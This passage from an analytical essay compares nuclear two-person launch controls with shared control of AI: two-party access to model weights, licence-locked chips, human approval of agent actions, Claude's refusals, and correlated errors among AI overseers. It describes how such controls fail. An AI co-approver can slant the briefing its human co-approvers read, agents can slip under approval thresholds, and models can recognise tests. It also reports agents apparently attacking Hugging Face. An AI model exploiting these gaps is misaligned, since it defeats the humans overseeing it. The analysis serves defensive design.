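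The same problem affects the president's options. If an AI system ranked 40 possible strikes and displayed three, he would still choose freely among the three. An adviser might argue for a fourth, or for waiting, but only if she knew the system had left it out. The system could also reduce the time for discussion. A fast assessment might give the president five more minutes to think, but it might instead persuade officials to shorten the whole process by five minutes.

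The officials who advise the president in an emergency conference are most useful when they base their views on separate evidence. The head of Strategic Command might rely on the warning data, an intelligence chief on agents' reports and intercepted messages about the enemy's plans, and the defense secretary on a call to his foreign counterpart. If they all read the same AI summary, they may all repeat its conclusion, and the president may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

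This is the common-cause failure that limits every k-of-n rule. If every official relies completely on the same mistaken assessment, asking ten of them is no safer than asking one. The crews further down the chain of command would not catch the mistake either, because they check only the codes.

Adding a second AI system would help only if it made different mistakes from the first. Two systems that learned from the same simulations and used data from the same satellites might agree because they had made the same mistake. A better precaution is to keep some people and sensors outside the system, have them report before they see its conclusion, and show the president where the sources disagree. This takes time, which is easier to spare when the United States is considering first use than when missiles appear to be on their way.

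### An AI system as the second key-holder

AI could also have the opposite role from the one it would have in a Dead Hand. A state could require an AI system's approval for a launch, or let it block an order, without giving it the power to launch. Such a system would be attractive because it would avoid some weaknesses of a human second official. Copies in several places would be hard to destroy together, the threat of dismissal would not influence the system, and it could compare an order with thousands of sensor readings in seconds.

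Whether it is sensible for a machine to hold a key depends on what the machine checks. By most accounts, Perimeter's sensors tested whether nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory, which is a narrow factual question. The United States could attach a similar condition to some of its launch orders. It is much harder to judge whether a strike is proportionate or whether an enemy is about to attack, and experts might disagree even after days of discussion. A machine's output on these questions would reflect choices by its designers that no voter or legislator had examined.

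The most obvious danger is a false refusal, in which the machine blocks a genuine and justified order. Engineers can test a strong link thousands of times because they know the exact signal that should close it. They would have to test an AI system on examples of justified nuclear orders, and there are almost none in history. To be 95 per cent confident that it wrongly refused fewer than one order in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 realistic trials with no wrongful refusals. They could run that many simulations in a day, but nobody could show that the simulations resembled a nuclear war.

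An enemy would try to make the machine wrongly refuse a launch. If false data convincingly showed that no attack was under way, the enemy could disarm a state without destroying any of its missiles. The state could reduce this danger by requiring the machine's approval only for first use, so that a refusal could not block retaliation. But the machine would then have to determine whether an enemy had already attacked, and false data would be most useful to an enemy at that step. The Markey-Lieu bill also struggles to define the line between first use and retaliation.

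The president or his appointees could also manipulate the system. They could choose its developer, change its instructions, or withhold information that might lead it to refuse. If it refused an order, they could describe the situation slightly differently and ask again. A president who can ask as often as he likes has the same advantage as one who can pick the most compliant of several officials. Designers could limit the number of attempts, as they did with PALs, but a real change in the situation would sometimes justify a new request.

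An AI key-holder would also add little protection if it used the same warning data as the president. A false alarm that convinced the president would probably lead the machine to approve the launch too, and that approval might remove any remaining doubts. The president might even take less care with the decision, believing the machine would stop him if he was wrong.

Responsibility would also be hard to assign. Cox and Williams, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, see useful roles for AI in nuclear forces but insist that "accountable humans" must make the moral decision to use a weapon. Congress can question a defense secretary and a court martial can try an officer, but neither can hold a machine accountable for approving a massacre. They could investigate the people who built and approved the machine, but those people would have made their choices years earlier, without knowing what order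 it would receive.

Requiring an AI's consent to a launch would fit the wording of the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi better than its spirit. No weapon could be launched unless a person decided to use it, but a machine could prevent an elected leader from carrying out that decision. The block would be only advisory if officials could override it; otherwise, the machine would have a power over the president that the United States has never given any general.

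A machine could be useful with less power than a keyholder has. For instance, when no attack has been confirmed, an AI system that found a contradiction in the evidence could delay an order for a few minutes and send the contradiction to a named official, who would have to answer it. A false alarm from the machine would cause only a short delay, and an enemy who deceived it would gain little. The official would still need a legal right to refuse the order, which no American official has today when the order is lawful.

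## What carries over to shared control of AI systems?

Developers and researchers have applied the idea of shared control to AI in three ways. A company can require two people to approve access to a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model. Engineers have designed chips that would run only with a recent licence, and several states could jointly control the licences. An important act could require the consent of both people and AI systems, or an AI system could refuse to take part in it.

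A nuclear launch is rare and easy to define, whereas AI systems act constantly and quickly, and it is hard to specify in advance which of their acts matter. A warhead can only be in one place, but a thief can copy a model's weights.

### Two people for access to the weights

Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's monitoring and safeguards. In *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023), Anthropic called "two-party control" necessary for securing advanced AI and compared it to a vault that needs two people with two keys. Under this rule, no employee has standing access to the most important systems. Someone who needs access asks a colleague, gives a business reason and gets it for a limited time.

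Anthropic wanted the rule to cover every system used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. It said major technology companies already used this kind of control widely, but we can't infer from this general claim about the industry how any particular AI laboratory guards its weights.

By May 2025 Anthropic had automated the two-person rule for access to its own model weights, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). An employee must authenticate with a physical security key, write a justification and get authorisation from a second party at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. This was one of more than 100 new controls in the company's ASL-3 package, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4.

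The time limit works somewhat like withholding the unlock code from a missile crew, because employees ordinarily have no access that they could misuse. But a missile crew's code comes from far above the squadron, whereas an Anthropic employee needs only approval from "a second party". If 50 employees could approve one another's requests, the company would have a 2-of-50 rule, and any of 1,225 pairs could agree to open the system. Minuteman crews had a similar power in the early 1970s, before the Air Force moved the unlock code out of the launch centres.

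Anthropic emphasises a different benefit, that an outsider who takes over one employee's account is less likely to reach the weights. The attacker must also deceive or compromise a second person. That protection depends on the second person reading the request, and colleagues who see only honest requests may get into the habit of agreeing, as the nurses who double-checked medicines did.

The company also limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and an attacker can send out only one megabyte per second without setting off an alarm, copying them all would take more than 11 days, which gives the defenders time to notice. A PAL also delays a thief, and soldiers can use that time to recapture the warhead, but nobody can reliably recover every copy of a stolen file.

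### Which insiders does the rule cover?

The nuclear two-person rule is aimed mainly at people who already have access. Anthropic excluded most such people from the threats covered by the security standard that two-party control was supposed to help it meet. According to Anthropic (2026), the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until May 2025, when a revision excluded all "sophisticated insiders", whether or not a state had recruited them.

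The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request time-limited access to them. That includes everyone who can use the two-party system. The system makes it harder for such a person to steal weights alone, but Anthropic did not claim to be highly protected against them. When it announced the new protections, it said it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

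Critics also asked whether "insider" included people at other companies. Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose executives could arrange physical access to the machines. The critics took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, so they thought its promise to resist corporate espionage should cover theft by a cloud company. People at Anthropic replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every data centre it used, but that the policy did not cover theft arranged by a cloud company's executives. One of them had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and did not know why the policy referred to systems that process the weights.

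The wording matters because far more people can get near a machine than have permission to open the files on it. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including approval for access and protection against insiders. Even so, Anthropic's position is a little like that of the American officers at the Jupiter sites, who held a key while another country's troops controlled the gate.

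The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, although the details may change. One of the policy's recommendations for the whole industry is that developers of AI that could automate the work of large research teams should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO".

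American launch controls have no equivalent for the president. The company does not promise to meet this standard on its own. Its plans for that stage include keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by employees and AI systems. Logs can reveal misconduct by a chief executive, but somebody else must have the authority to act on them.

### Chips that stop without a licence

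A developer's internal rules do not restrict a thief who has taken a model's weights or a rival who has trained a similar model. Controls on chips might restrict both, because running a powerful model takes a lot of specialised hardware. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each AI chip. Each block would do a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as addition or routing data, and would stop working without recent authorisation.

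When the chip is switched on, each block starts with a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature, increases its allowance, and then reduces the allowance as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops. An old licence can't be reused because the next request contains a different number.

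A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. In the main design, the blocks contain only a public key, which can verify signatures but not create them, so taking the chip apart would not reveal how to make licences. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of a modern AI chip's area.

In a Minuteman squadron, a launch can go ahead if the other crews stay silent, whereas Petrie's chips stop if they receive no signal. He chose this design because an "off" signal might never reach a chip in a hidden, shielded building. The design favours "never" over "always" in the always/never dilemma, so losing every copy of the licensing keys would permanently disable the chips. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup, like each extra copy of a PAL code, gives a thief another target.

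The length of a licence involves a similar trade-off. Licences could arrive by any channel, including a storage device carried by hand, so the chips would not need an internet connection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that if a licence lasts three months, an operator can ignore new rules for up to three months. If licences lasted only a few days, the chips could be stopped sooner, but a long communications failure could shut down a legitimate data centre.

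These chips are still a proposal. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gave controls built into hardware its lowest readiness rating, which it uses for technologies without even a working prototype. Existing chips would also lack the blocks, and Petrie expects new designs to take years to replace them. That estimate may be optimistic, since many American weapons in Europe still had no PALs 12 years after Kennedy's order.

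### Which states would hold the licensing keys?

Petrie leaves open who would authorise the chips, but mentions national regulators and countries that have signed an agreement. He suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate in using the keys, so that stealing one key would not be enough.

An earlier proposal came closer to a k-of-n rule among states. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors the chip and can enforce rules. The power to set those rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. The chips could also require several states to approve certain actions, such as starting a large training run.

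Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how states might divide this power. Their options use a different voting rule for each decision:

| Decision | Who must agree | Effect on one state |
|---|---|---|
| Change the rules on the chips | Every approving state | It can veto a change |
| Extend the current rules when they expire | A majority of approving states | It cannot shut down everyone's chips alone |
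| License a particular chip | Any one of several major states | It can keep the chip running when others object |

The last row is a 1-of-*n* rule for running a chip, which is the same as an *n*-of-*n* rule for stopping one. It protects a country from rivals who want to switch off its data centres, but it also lets one permissive government continue a dangerous project. Nuclear designers found it easier to decide which act should need several keys, because an unauthorised launch was plainly worse than a delay. With AI, states may fear losing the use of their own chips as much as they fear what a rival does with its chips.

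The majority rule for extensions is meant to stop one state from coercing the others. If every state had to approve each extension, a state that had secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign, which would disable everyone else's chips while its own kept working. Under a majority rule it could not do this alone, although in a group of three, two states could still threaten the third. If any one state could extend the rules by itself, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres.

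Aarne and Petrie also discuss rule changes by supermajority. If a change needed seven of ten votes, a state would need four votes to block it. They expect major powers to insist on a veto, because other states could otherwise agree on rules that slow down the chips or models one country depends on. A veto risks letting the state most willing to accept danger decide how strict the rules can be.

States that do not trust each other could each supply part of the lock on a chip. In one design, two rival blocs build separate security processors to the same specification, and the chip shuts down if the processors' outputs differ. Each bloc can then rely on its own processor to expose a hidden flaw in the other's. But either bloc might be able to stop the chips by making its processor give a different output. Bellovin's safeguard for computer administrators also relies on duplication, requiring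 two people to make the same change separately.

An agreement enforced through locked chips could be harder to abandon than a written promise. The wartime agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill on using the bomb ended within five years. Under the chip proposal, no state could rewrite the rules alone. A country able to make advanced chips could still withdraw by producing unlocked ones, but it would need time to build up a supply, and others might notice.

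### When a person cannot check every act

Licences control who can run AI on a chip, and rules about workloads can limit some of what they run, but many harmful acts look like ordinary computing at the level of the chip. Another approach is to require human consent before an AI system does something important. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk published by FAR.AI, proposes this as a "leash". The AI would have to explain its reasons and the benefits and drawbacks, and might quiz the person to check that they understood.

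This is a stricter form of consent than turning a key. A missile officer confirms that an order is genuine and learns almost nothing about the reasons for it. A person approving an AI agent's acts would judge whether each act was a good idea, which takes much longer. In the Sydney hospital study, the second nurse spent 6.4 minutes on each check. At that pace, a person could approve 75 acts in an eight-hour shift, and an AI agent might propose that many in a few minutes.

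Reid, O'Callaghan and other researchers at Australia's Gradient Institute expect this problem to grow as AI agents interact. Their *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) includes oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures.

People therefore have to choose which acts need approval. The talk suggests large transactions and acts that seriously affect someone, such as firing them. Any such boundary leaves gaps. If payments above $10,000 need approval, an agent could make 20 payments of $600 to the same supplier without asking anyone, even if it didn't intend to evade the rule.

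The proposed leash also has no separate mechanism to enforce it. The AI system itself would decide which acts were important enough to ask about, so if it wrongly judged an act unimportant, it would go ahead without asking. As with PALs, it would be safer to build some of the control into equipment, such as a payment system that refuses large transfers until two people approve them.

The speaker expects companies to want to drop the approval requirement because it slows work down. Strategic Air Command resisted launch locks for a similar reason. There could also be pressure to require approval for too many actions. The speaker says New York's subway still has conductors because their union lobbied for them, and he fears that other professions would likewise press regulators to restrict AI.

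The nuclear approach fits best where a decision about an AI system is rare, serious and easy to recognise. Examples include giving someone access to a model's weights, starting a very large training run, connecting a model to a power grid's controls or publishing the weights. Publication deserves particular care because it is practically irreversible. Barnett and colleagues warn that once powerful models spread, controlling them could become impossible.

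### An AI system that refuses

Seizing power has usually required many soldiers, officials and other workers to cooperate, and some of them could refuse. If AI systems did that work, a leader might no longer need those people. Anthropic gives this as a reason for wanting Claude to refuse in their place. In its constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to behave, the company asks Claude not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It counts a takeover by a group of people, including its own employees, among the most catastrophic outcomes.

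Claude is supposed to consider whether the purpose of a request is legitimate, which is more than the US Air Force asks of its missile crews.

The constitution also limits how Claude should refuse. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage under which Claude may keep its reasons to itself but should be open about not helping, like a "transparent conscientious objector". Claude is expected to go no further than that when it disagrees with Anthropic. It therefore withholds its own vote but cannot block anyone else's, and a person it refuses can try another company's model or do the work by hand.

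Claude's expected behaviour is less clear when the people controlling it have no legitimate authority. *Three Ways to Make Claude's Constitution Better* gives the example of a mercenary group running Claude on stolen weights. The limit on how far Claude may oppose Anthropic would not apply in that case, and the essay calls for more examples of what Claude should do in such cases.

Claude may also know too little to recognise a seizure of power. Someone could ask one copy to draft a list of officials, another to plan road closures and a third to write a television announcement, and each request might look innocent. The copies would be much like the technicians on older American submarines, who prepared the missiles without seeing the launch order.

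Anyone who controls the weights may also be able to remove the refusal by training the model further. Anthropic acknowledges that safeguards in general are probably easy to remove this way. An AI system's refusal is therefore a weak check on people who can retrain it, unless someone else must approve the change. Anthropic requires additional reviews for some changes to the code repositories that contain its weights and security systems. It also uses Claude to help people review routine changes, so people and AI already share some of this checking.

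Developers can test refusals by AI systems more thoroughly than governments can test missile crews. They can put a model through thousands of invented coups and compare its answers, whereas an officer who has been through one surprise drill will expect the next. But models are increasingly able to recognise tests, as Anthropic acknowledges in its policy, so their good behaviour in tests may not predict what they would do in a real coup attempt.

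### Copies of one model are not independent

An AI key-holder is easy to duplicate, so a company might ask three copies of a model to vote on each request. This would catch some random slips but do little about a mistake that the model learned in training or a false document that all three copies read. The share of failures with a common cause, β in the earlier calculation, may be close to 1 for copies with the same information.

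AI agents can also act together to do harm. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI said that a group of its agents had probably attacked the company Hugging Face that July.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four possible answers, two models picking wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Models with the same developer or design had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies.

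Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025): models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Both studies mostly used questions with known answers, so they don't measure how often two models would wrongly approve the same dangerous act. They do show that using a second AI system from a different company does not by itself make it independent. Giving the second system different evidence, or having a person check the original documents, may help more.

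### Two people and one AI system

Suppose a laboratory lets any two of three key-holders, two people and an AI system, approve access to its model weights. Each key-holder approves one harmful request in ten. If their errors are independent, at least two of them will approve the same harmful request 2.8 per cent of the time.

Now suppose the AI system also writes the briefing that both people read. When the system identifies a harmful request, the briefing helps, and each person's chance of wrongly approving it falls to 5 per cent. When the system misses the harm, the briefing misleads them, and that chance rises to 55 per cent. Each person still wrongly approves 10 per cent of harmful requests overall (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 55), so testing either person alone would show no change.

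The group does much worse. The AI system wrongly approves in 10 per cent of cases, and the group then makes the same mistake if at least one of the two people agrees. The chance of that is 1 − 0.45², or about 80 per cent. In the other 90 per cent of cases, the group is wrong only if both people are, which has a chance of 0.05², or 0.25 per cent. The group's overall error rate is therefore 8.2 per cent, almost three times the original rate and not much better than letting the AI system decide alone.

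The table compares this rule with two stricter ones. The last column assumes that each key-holder also wrongly refuses one good request in ten, independently of the others.

| Who must approve | Harmful requests approved, all judge separately | AI briefs one person | AI briefs both people | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 6.4% | 8.2% | 2.8% |
| Both people | 1% | 1% | 3.3% | 19% |
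| Both people and the AI system | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 27.1% |

All these figures are invented, and a very good briefing could make the people more accurate overall. But the any-two rule has a further weakness if the AI system wants a harmful request approved. The system already has one vote, so it needs to persuade only one of the two people, and it controls the information they receive. Requiring both people to approve removes that advantage, but they would refuse many more good requests.

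A laboratory could probably tolerate those refusals when the request is for access to weights, because an employee can usually correct the request and try again the next day. It could also have each person read the original request and record a decision before seeing the AI system's briefing. It could then require anyone who wants to change a refusal to an approval to explain to the other person what the briefing added.
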